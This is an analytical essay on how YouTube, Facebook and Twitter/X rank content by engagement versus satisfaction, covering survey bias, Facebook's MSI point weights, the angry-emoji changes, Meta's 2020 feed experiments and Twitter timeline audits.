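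Most of the paper is about training one network to predict so many things at once. Training it to predict one behaviour can make it worse at predicting another, especially when the two are only loosely related. Zhao and colleagues divided part of the network into "experts", smaller networks shared by all the prediction tasks, and trained it to weight the experts differently for each task. In a live test on YouTube, a version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey satisfaction by 3.07% compared with a smaller conventional network. A conventional network using as much computation as the eight-expert version raised them by 0.10% and 1.89% compared with the same smaller network, so the new design accounts for only part of the improvement.

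The test shows that better predictions can raise viewing time and reported satisfaction together. It doesn't show how much the satisfaction predictions contributed, because both kinds of network it compared made those predictions. To measure that, YouTube would have to compare the same system with and without them.

When Fortune (2019) reported that April on YouTube's new internal measures of quality, the company declined to comment on them or say whether it had abandoned watch time. Goodrow's later account suggests that it added surveys without dropping the older signals. He also told video makers that the balance between signals varies by viewer (Tubefilter, 2021). Some people are content to watch small parts of many videos, so the software may use total minutes for one person and the share of each video watched for another.

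### From a few answers to everyone

Most people never fill in a survey about most of what they watch, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it does get to predict how every other viewer would have rated a video. To check the model, the company keeps some answers out of the training data and compares them with the predictions.

This check can miss a serious error if some viewers are more likely than others to answer the survey. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video, and half are pleased and half regret it. If 4% of the pleased viewers answer but only 1% of the others do, YouTube receives 20 good ratings and 5 bad ones. A model trained on such answers will predict that 80% of viewers were pleased, not 50%. The answers YouTube held back come from the same sort of people, so they will also be about 80% positive and the model will appear accurate. If annoyed viewers are more likely to answer,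 the model could instead underestimate how many viewers were pleased.

A company can correct for some of this. If young people answer less often than older people, it can give each young person's answer more weight. But this works only if the company can observe how people who answer differ from those who don't. If willingness to answer depends on the regret itself, reweighting by age or viewing history may leave much of the error in place. Zhao and colleagues mention a related gap. People can rate only videos they have clicked on and watched, so the ratings contain little information about viewers who saw the thumbnail and sensibly ignored it.

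Surveys would have limits even if the sample were perfect and every answer honest. A viewer might rate a video differently the next morning than right after watching it, and viewers don't all use the stars the same way. Goodrow writes that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still doesn't want to recommend them. Human evaluators judge the reliability of news and information, and YouTube trains models to extend their judgements to the whole site. These judgements can override both clicks and surveys. After YouTube began demoting "borderline" content in 2019, the time Americans spent watching it through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

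That policy aims at the public good as much as individual satisfaction, though the two don't always conflict. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid material, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

Google engineers were still working on a YouTube model with multiple predictions in 2023, when *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Gilmer, Wei and colleagues, 2023) addressed failures in its training. YouTube also still talks publicly about satisfaction. In 2025, Search Engine Journal reported remarks by YouTube's Todd Beaupré, who said that the company wanted to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. It uses surveys and other feedback for this, alongside click rates and watch time. Beaupré said the home page tries to find whatever will make a particular viewer "happy today". Software that really predicted this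 would sometimes have to recommend nothing, because a viewer may be happier if they stop watching.

### What happens when viewers say no

Viewers can also use buttons to reject YouTube's recommendations without waiting for a survey. Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested these buttons in *Does This Button Work?*, a study for Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox. The study used data from 22,722 volunteers who installed RegretsReporter, a tool that recorded their recommendations and could add a "Stop Recommending" button to videos.

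The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. In four of them, pressing the button sent YouTube one kind of feedback: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. Mozilla explains that the button sent nothing for the control group, which showed how often unwanted videos would have come back without feedback.

A "bad recommendation" was a video similar to one that the participant had already rejected. Research assistants judged the similarity of some pairs of videos, and a machine-learning model trained for the purpose handled the rest. The study then compared the rate of bad recommendations in each group with the rate in the control group:

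| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

For every 100 bad recommendations the control group received, a group of the same size using "Not interested" would have received about 89. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* describes a user who removed a video about what eating cookie dough every week did to a grandmother's bones. Within a week, YouTube was recommending similar medical stories about people who had eaten silica gel or too many antacids, and it was still doing so three months later.

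The volunteers chose to install the tool, so they probably cared more about their recommendations than most users do. Tubefilter (2022) also points out that Firefox competes with Google's Chrome browser, which gives Mozilla an interest in criticising YouTube. Neither point undermines the comparison between groups, because volunteers were randomly assigned the type of feedback they sent, but both make it less certain that the same percentages apply to all users. People who rejected many videos also contributed more pairs, which could have affected the results, though Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that other ways of calculating the rates made no meaningful difference.

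YouTube objected mainly to how Mozilla defined success. Its spokesperson Elena Hernandez told Android Central that people can block a video or a channel, but that the controls deliberately don't remove whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. In a statement published by Deccan Herald, she also said Mozilla had ignored how YouTube's systems work.

The reply is partly right, since someone who rejects one video about broken bones may still want other medical stories, and a dislike may reflect only the quality of one video. But the worry about echo chambers applies more to political videos than to ones about cookie dough, and it doesn't explain why people should lack an effective way to say they are tired of a subject. A dismissal is among the clearest evidence the company can get that someone has had enough, yet the ranking software treats it as one signal among many.

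*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* surveyed 300 American adults and found that 44% hadn't known about the "Not interested" button. Of those who had, 83% had often used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5. This result is more favorable than Mozilla's, but it measures people's impressions, not what YouTube went on to recommend.

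### What only YouTube can verify

Outsiders could test the buttons because anyone can press them. They can also ask viewers how satisfied they are, but only YouTube can turn off the satisfaction predictions for half its users and see what changes. Only YouTube knows how many people answer its surveys, how they differ from those who don't, and how heavily the system weights predicted satisfaction relative to predicted watch time.

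YouTube's launch decisions would be just as informative. In 2012 it accepted a 20% fall in views because it believed watch time was the better measure. The equivalent now would be to release a change that raises satisfaction but reduces watch time. YouTube didn't have to make that choice in the live test that Zhao and colleagues published, because both measures rose. Its internal records would show how often it has faced the choice and which measure it favored.

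## Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced a change to its News Feed, the personalised stream of posts where users spent most of their time on the site. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product teams to aim for "more meaningful social interactions" instead of "relevant content", as Fortune (2018) reported. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it, the kind of tradeoff that YouTube's published test had avoided.

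### Why Facebook changed the goal

Zuckerberg said publicly that the change was meant to improve people's well-being. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming media, especially video, did people less good than interacting with each other. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, said the software would predict which posts people might want to discuss with friends and show them higher in the feed.

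Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reported that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually stop coming. They never established the cause of the decline, but they suspected that professionally made video was part of it. In a training video, one employee said Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Both motives were reasons to promote conversation over passive viewing, so we can't tell from the announcement alone which mattered more.

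Most of the evidence about what followed comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to American regulators and Congress in 2021. Many are notes by individual employees, which contain Facebook's own numbers but may express only the writer's opinions. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a presentation whose conclusions colleagues disputed in the comments. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* reports a former employee's view that the company's internal "posting culture" makes the leaks easy to misread.

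### How the points worked

Facebook called the new metric MSI, after "meaningful social interactions". *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's article for CNN Business, draws on a leaked December 2017 note about how staff built the metric in little more than a month. Staff surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Staff also studied experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write in response.

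The weights therefore reflected both what users valued and what would get them to post. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, pointed out to Metz that the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A survey that doesn't ask about content can show that a comment means more than a like, but not whether a kind comment means more than an insult.

For the first half of 2018 the note gives these values:

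| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different "tokens" (roughly, words). Facebook could then multiply the points according to how close the two people were, such as by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz give the same values, except that they put some event replies at 30. Facebook used the points to measure how well the feed was doing and arranged the feed to maximize them.

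Here are two invented posts, with all the interactions between friends and a closeness multiplier of 1:

| | Photo of a new puppy | Argument about a bike lane |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 100 | 10 |
| Reactions ("love" / "angry") | 10 | 20 |
| Significant comments | 3 | 40 |
| Reshares without text | 0 | 5 |
| Total points | 240 | 1,335 |

The photograph drew 113 responses and the argument only 75, but the argument scored more than five times as much. Even if all the arguing were between strangers, it would still score higher, at about 400 points. Two angry neighbours could have written all forty comments, and the fortieth would have added as many points as the first. MSI counted conversation instead of minutes, but like the older metrics it had no upper limit.

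Weighting comments heavily makes some sense, because a comment takes more effort than a like, and forty comments might come from people comforting a widow. But the post earns the same points whatever the comments say. Similarly, two viewers who each watch nine videos can have the same session length even if one of them wanted to watch only five.

### What happened to Facebook use

Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Metz, citing an internal note from November 2019, reports that time spent looking at the News Feed rose during 2018, along with daily users and revenue. Time in the feed may have risen while time on the whole platform fell, but the conflict between the two reports leaves it uncertain how much viewing time Facebook gave up.

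According to one memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But many users told data scientists in repeated surveys that summer that the quality of their feeds had fallen. The published accounts don't give the percentage.

The commercial gain was uneven. By April 2018 Facebook had found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September it was combining MSI with more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions".

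Facebook's switch partly tests whether a company can fix a metric just by being patient. Zuckerberg had publicly accepted that people would spend less time on Facebook in the short run, for the good of the community and the business "over the long term". The longer horizon may have helped Facebook give up some passive viewing, but the formula still had no way to distinguish a friendly conversation from a hostile one.

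### How publishers and parties adapted

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares, with many people attacking BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. Articles on animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

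BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year, so Peretti had an interest in blaming the ranking. But that November, a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers. A provocative headline can attract both comments and clicks, so the comments may not have caused the clicks. Either way, a publisher who wanted traffic had a reason to provoke people.

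Political parties also told Facebook that the change had pushed them toward negative posts. Two researchers wrote in an internal report in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had moved its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had found that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and Facebook heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own explanations of their conduct, and they had an incentive to blame the algorithm rather than their own choices. A count of their posts before and after January 2018 would be stronger evidence.

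Outside measurements point the same way but don't isolate the cause. A 2019 report, cited by Nieman Lab (2021), found that articles on abortion, religion and guns did well after the change and that "angry" was the dominant reaction on many pages. Constella Intelligence, a risk-protection firm, counted 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months. However, that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have raised tempers under any ranking formula.

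In testimony to the British Parliament in October 2021, Haugen said that "anger and hate is the easiest way to grow on Facebook". Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and noted correctly that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. But Facebook's researchers had made the narrower claim that the formula gave publishers and political parties a reason to post nastier things.

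### Repairing the formula

Facebook's best-known fix was to reduce the weight it gave the angry emoji. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, used the leaked documents to trace the changes for the Washington Post. An angry reaction counted as much as five likes in 2017, four from 2018, one and a half in 2020, and nothing from September of that year.

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed giving different emotions different weights that year, but the company decided at the last minute not to do so worldwide. Some employees defended anger, and one argued that posts provoking it might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. Later research found that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts.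 According to Metz, the team behind the July 2020 proposal consulted communications staff about whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend.

After Facebook cut the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. Users were as active on Facebook as before, so the company lost nothing measurable by making this adjustment and could have made it earlier.

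The angry emoji's importance is easy to exaggerate. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that Facebook gave "love" the same weight as "angry". A 2020 document counted 429 million angry reactions a week, against 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. At five points each, anger would have contributed about 2.1 billion points and love 55 billion. Anger mattered because it was concentrated on particular kinds of posts. Even on those posts, comments could matter more. The bike-lane argument would still have 1,235 points without those from angry reactions.

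Another fix dealt with reshares, which internal researchers had found to contain a disproportionate amount of misinformation, toxicity and violent content. A component called "downstream MSI" raised a post in someone's feed if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares, including strangers, would comment on it or share it. Facebook reduced this component for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after early tests showed that doing so cut the spread of false content.

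Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending it more broadly. In an April 2020 memo, she reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Her account of the meeting suggests that Facebook's two motives from 2018 now conflicted. Facebook had introduced MSI as a stand-in for well-being, but a loss of MSI had become a reason to reject a change meant to protect users. In written answers to the US Senate, Facebook (2021) described its priorities differently, saying it would not consider a team successful if the team's changes increased both engagement and problematic content.

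In the leaked plan for Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, staff proposed a month-long trial in countries at risk of violence. The trial would divide 3% of users among three restrictions on viral content and use 1% as a control group. One restriction would remove predictions of downstream sharing from the ranking of all posts. The team would judge the results by inflammatory content and misinformation, but also by "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

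Because scores had no ceiling, demoting harmful posts did not always work. Facebook could cut a harmful post's ranking score in half, which usually pushed it far down the feed because the average post scored a few hundred. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that a few posts scored as much as a billion. Halving such a score still left the post at the top, and it would take about 22 halvings to bring it down to an ordinary level. Some weights were also very large. Live video, which Facebook wanted to encourage, could be weighted up to 600 times, until the company capped the figure at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

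### Turning the ranking off

If ranked feeds do political damage, people who stop using them should be better off. Facebook (now Meta) tested this with outside academics during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users to either the normal ranked feed or one that showed the newest posts first. According to Dawn, the experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December and included around 40,000 participants across Facebook and Instagram.

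People with chronological feeds liked, shared and commented less, and spent less time on both platforms. Cunningham and colleagues give average drops of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, adds that participants moved some of their time to TikTok and YouTube. Facebook's ranking was better in some ways and worse in others than the chronological feed, which cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds.

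Political attitudes barely moved. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation on issues, in hostility between supporters of the two parties, or in political knowledge. Related experiments from the same project reached similar conclusions:

- About 194,000 people consented to an experiment in which the treatment group saw no reshares at all. Iyer reports less political news and less from untrustworthy sources, but no difference in polarisation. The participants were unusually active users: the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user, and the group without reshares spent 64% more, which works out to about 5% less time than the control group.
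- *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment with 23,377 users that cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. It had no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes.
- *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports a reduction of about 70% in what people saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, again without any measurable effect on attitudes.

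These results are strong evidence against the idea that Facebook's ranking was quickly polarising its users. They are less informative about MSI. No group received the pre-2018 feed, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of the new weights. The outcomes were also mostly political, so the experiments could have missed people who regretted the time they spent arguing even though their opinions didn't change.

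*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter, points out that the Meta research could not undo ranking's effect on what people posted by changing one person's feed. For example, a Polish party whose posts had become 80% negative would appear just as negative in a chronological feed. Three months may also have been too short to reverse the effect of years of earlier exposure, a limitation that Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* mentions in reporting a later experiment on X.

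Michael Wagner, the academic the project appointed as its observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

### The emergency measures of 2020

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues didn't report them. The control group, which kept the normal ranking, therefore saw an unusually cautious version of it for part of the experiment.

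Bagchi and colleagues used separate data from Meta on links to over a thousand news outlets and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020 to early March 2021. That period includes roughly the last seven weeks of the thirteen-week experiment in which Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

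The emergency measures could account for about half of the ranked feed's apparent advantage over the chronological feed. For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained about 59. If the measures reduced that number by 24% throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would have contained about 78 without them. This estimate is crude because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the measures didn't cover the whole period.

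The dispute matters less for the findings on attitudes. The experiment that removed about 70% of content from untrustworthy sources changed exposure far more than the emergency measures appear to have, and it didn't measurably change attitudes either. Still, a control feed without those measures might have produced a larger difference, and Guess and colleagues acknowledged that another ranking system could have given different results.

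The measures also show that Facebook could reduce such content quickly when it chose to. Facebook later withdrew the measures. Bagchi and colleagues cite claims by some employees, in internal documents and interviews, that the company did so for the sake of growth.

### Less politics in the feed

In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking the News Feed, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits. User surveys had also prompted a wider effort to show less political content.

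*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes many changes Facebook made to demote news and posts about elections and social issues. Lowering the reward for political comments addresses the incentive that Peretti and the parties had described. Demoting all news is much less targeted, since it also hides accurate reporting from people who came to Facebook for it and does nothing about quarrels over celebrities or bike lanes.

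## Twitter and X feeds tested against what users say they want

Meta's 2020 experiments mostly measured political attitudes, so they couldn't show whether people wanted the posts the ranking gave them. The computer scientist Smitha Milli and five colleagues asked Twitter users that question in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, published in 2025. Twitter's software ranked tweets by revealed preference, which it estimated from behaviour. The researchers compared that ranking with stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked.

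### Two timelines for each person

The team recruited 806 American adults through a website for paid research work in February 2023, five months before Twitter became X. All of them used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each person's ranked timeline and covered the page so the person couldn't read them. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. This second list shows roughly what people would see if their feed depended only on whom they chose to follow. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both lists.

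Participants rated tweets from both timelines, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered it political, they also said which way it leaned, whether the author was attacking the other side, and how it affected their view of people on the left and right. They then said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. People could take part up to four times, and the team collected 1,730 usable sets of answers.

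The averages below come from the audit's supplement. Emotion ratings run from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). In the last two rows, "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. The final column gives the difference in standard deviations, which measure how much chronological timelines vary between participants.

| | Chronological | Ranked | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
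| Anger felt by the reader | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Tweets attacking the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Wanted, all tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Wanted, political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

If timelines varied along a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average ranked timeline angrier than about 68% of chronological ones. Among political tweets, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75. But most tweets in both timelines provoked little anger. If the rates for the first ten tweets held for the rest, someone who read thirty tweets would see about one extra political attack.

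The last two rows are the most relevant to engagement as a proxy. In Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline than with a chronological one. In the audit, users wanted the ranked timeline's tweets only very slightly more than the chronological timeline's, and its political tweets less. The drop for political tweets is equivalent to about six in every hundred going from "yes" to "indifferent". People still said "yes" to political tweets far more often than "no" in both timelines, so the drop doesn't mean that users rejected what the ranking chose.

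Readers reported more of all four emotions with the ranked timeline, including anger. The researchers had expected it to leave them happier and less angry, because companies test whether rankings bring people back. After reading ranked tweets, readers also felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side. These were reactions to single tweets, and they may fade.

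The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The chronological timeline is also an imperfect baseline, because ranking influences which accounts people discover and follow. As in Meta's experiments, ranking may also have changed what everyone writes, so comparing the two timelines could understate its effect.

### Ranking by stated preference

The researchers then simulated a timeline based on participants' answers. They kept the ten highest-scoring of the twenty or so tweets each participant had rated, breaking ties at random. This selection was happier than Twitter's ranked timeline and contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and political hostility.

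Much of the improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents, which accounted for almost all of the drop in partisanship. The selection was less hostile because fewer tweets attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. It also didn't differ significantly from Twitter's timeline in how it made readers feel about either side.

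In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) estimated that Twitter's ranking amplified far-left accounts by 22% for far-left participants who followed them. The study had only 51 such participants, and the plausible range was 5% to 43%.

The pattern may be particular to politics. Agan and colleagues found that engagement ranking on Facebook showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and that ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. The Twitter team suggests that people may favour their political side by considered choice as well as by reflex, in which case asking them what they want won't remove that preference.

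A small change to the simulation avoided the problem. The average rating was about 0.5, which is only possible if at least half of the answers were "yes", so chance must often have decided which of the wanted tweets made the top ten. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of tweets without political hostility, hostile content fell sharply and readers didn't see more from their own side. This didn't override anyone's stated preference, but the researchers still had to choose civility as the tiebreaker.

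Nobody used either of these simulated timelines. Half of the tweets in the pool came from the engagement ranking, and a platform choosing from thousands of posts might find civil posts from political opponents that people would gladly read.

### Inferring value from a rare button

Any platform that ranks by survey answers has to predict most of them, as YouTube does, and this is hard. One company said at the workshop behind the report by Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real survey answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation.

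Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to infer value from behaviour instead. Belli worked at Twitter, Milli was an intern there, and Hardt was a paid consultant. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact V about each recommendation, and tried to calculate

P(V = 1 | everything the user did).

A company could then rank by this probability instead of by hand-picked weights for likes, replies and clicks. The calculation needs an "anchor", one behaviour whose meaning the designer already knows. On Twitter this was the "See less often" button, which the researchers assumed nobody ever presses on something they value. They did not use the like as the anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

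The method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else the user did, the chance of pressing the button depends on whether they value the item.
- Pressing it doesn't lead to any of the other recorded behaviours.
- Once someone has pressed it, the earlier steps that made pressing more likely, such as opening the item, reveal nothing more about its value.

The researchers applied this to three days of data on notifications that Twitter's software chose to send. First they drew a diagram of which behaviours depend on others. For example, a person has to open a notification before replying to the tweet. Then they used notifications sent at random to estimate how people respond to ones they don't value, assuming that people valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones.

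An invented example shows how the anchor is used to calculate a number. Suppose people click on 10% of random notifications. Of 100,000 chosen notifications, the model treats 50,000 as unwanted, and at that rate about 5,000 of those get a click. If people press "See less often" on 100 of the clicked notifications, the rate for unwanted ones is 100 out of 5,000, or 2%. Suppose 1,000 clicked notifications also got a reply, and people pressed the button on two of them. At a 2% rate, two presses suggest that about 100 of the 1,000 were unwanted, so the model estimates a 90% chance that a user valued a tweet they replied to.

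Milli and colleagues compared three diagrams. The simplest treated all behaviours as unrelated once it is known whether the user valued the notification. The second included the required steps, such as opening before replying. The third added a link from opening or clicking to "See less often", because people usually looked at a tweet before deciding they didn't want it. The table gives the estimated chance that the user valued the notification, given each behaviour.

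| Behaviour | Simplest diagram | Second diagram | Full diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Watching a video | 0% | 25% | 77% |
| Reply | 36% | 57% | 93% |
| Like | 58% | 67% | 95% |
| Retweet | 68% | 72% | 96% |
| Staying on the tweet over 20 seconds | 2% | 30% | 99% |

The full diagram also captured interactions between signals that a simple weighted sum would miss. When someone stayed in the app for a long time, the probability of value was 91% if the notification had brought them there, but only 64% if they were already using the app when they clicked.

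From the same three days of data, the researchers estimated the chance that a long look at a tweet indicates value as 2%, 30% or 99%, depending on which diagram they used. The simplest diagram produced impossible negative probabilities, which they set to zero. They preferred the full diagram because its results matched what they expected, so that match can't count as independent confirmation. They proposed further tests, including whether the estimates predict survey answers and whether more people complain or leave when a platform uses them, but their paper doesn't report results for either.

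Old engagement metrics can also affect the estimates. If Twitter had already tuned its notifications to attract clicks, people would click more on the chosen notifications than on random ones whether or not they valued them more, and the model would treat those clicks as evidence of value. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this and call that step a rough heuristic. The "See less often" button also misses people who can't stop using Twitter, because in the two-selves model, someone whose impulsive self is in control isn't likely to press it.

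### Why replies are poor evidence of what people value

People often reply to posts they dislike, and newer evidence from X suggests this matters for ranking. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American users in autumn 2024 and asked which basic values, such as tradition, caring or protecting nature, mattered to them. A language model identified the values expressed in posts. The researchers measured how closely two rankings of the values agreed, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

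The values in posts from accounts people followed correlated moderately with their own values, at 0.30. The values that X's "For You" feed was more likely to promote correlated with users' own values at −0.15. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a repeat study it was slightly positive for Republicans. Among other things, the feed promoted posts about tradition and following rules and demoted posts about caring. Epstein and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that the platform amplifies conservative content, including a 2026 study in *Nature* by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues.

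The researchers suspect that replies explain part of the mismatch. Likes and reposts correlated with people's stated values at between 0.22 and 0.41, but replies barely correlated with them (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). X's 2023 weights counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a predicted like, so a user who keeps arguing with opponents could be shown more and more posts to argue with. The lower reply weight of August 2026 would reduce that ratio to ten if the like weight is unchanged.

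The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and about 65 of those (6.8%) were replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Even so, their result casts doubt on the 93% that Milli and colleagues assigned to replies, because someone enjoying a fight may never press "See less often", and the model would then count the fight as valued.

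### Changing the feed in field experiments

Unlike the two audits, the experiment in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024) changed what people saw. It did so without X's cooperation, using an extension for the Chrome and Edge browsers. Each time a participant loaded the "For You" feed, X sent a batch of 35 posts, including five advertisements. The extension intercepted the batch before it appeared and sent the text to the researchers' server, where a language model picked out the political posts and the software rescored and reordered them according to the participant's experimental group. The browser then showed the altered feed, sometimes with a short survey inside it.

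The reordering changed affective polarisation, meaning how much people dislike supporters of the other party. Meta's experiments found no significant change in it. The results may differ because switching to a chronological feed changed many things at once, while the extension targeted hostile political posts.

According to the Twitter audit's discussion of the experiment, moving hostile posts down didn't reduce how much people liked and shared posts. This is encouraging, but a platform that sells advertising would also want to know about time spent and return visits. The extension could only rearrange posts X had already chosen. If X itself demoted hostile posts for all users, people would also have less reason to write them, so the full effect could be larger.

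Turning ranking off altogether clearly reduces use. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological timeline from 2016, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 paper that found this group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Their rate of "marginally abusive" tweets was also about 8% higher, though here too the ranked feed included quality terms. A short trial can understate the drop in use. In an early Facebook test, time spent had fallen by only 3% after ten days on a largely chronological feed, but it was still falling when the test ended.

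### What the companies say about quality and retention

Cunningham and colleagues reported on a workshop whose 18 participants generally believed that many kinds of quality score raise long-term retention when platforms use them in ranking. A quality score rates the post itself and is the same for every user. Platforms get these scores from paid raters, models trained on the raters' judgements, or rules such as whether a website gets much traffic from outside Facebook.

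The best public examples involve content that disappoints people. In the Facebook test without some quality terms, the harm to activity appeared only in the long run. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but it later recovered and overtook the comparison group's.

The evidence that using surveys improves retention is weaker. Several platforms said that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers was correlated with long-term retention, but that other models were not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this. It is easier to show that content improves, though neither of the following Facebook results shows that people came back more often. In a 15-day test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by whether people would call them "worth your time" cut views of misinformation by 12%. In 2022, Facebook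 used clicks on the small "X" that hides a post to predict what people would dislike. Ranking with these predictions raised the "worth your time" measure by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%.

Another promising signal is approval from people who usually disagree. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments that attracted a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. Twitter used a similar idea to choose which user-written corrections to show under tweets. Ranking posts this way might counter the side effect of the stated-preference timeline, since a post that only one side likes would get less of a boost.

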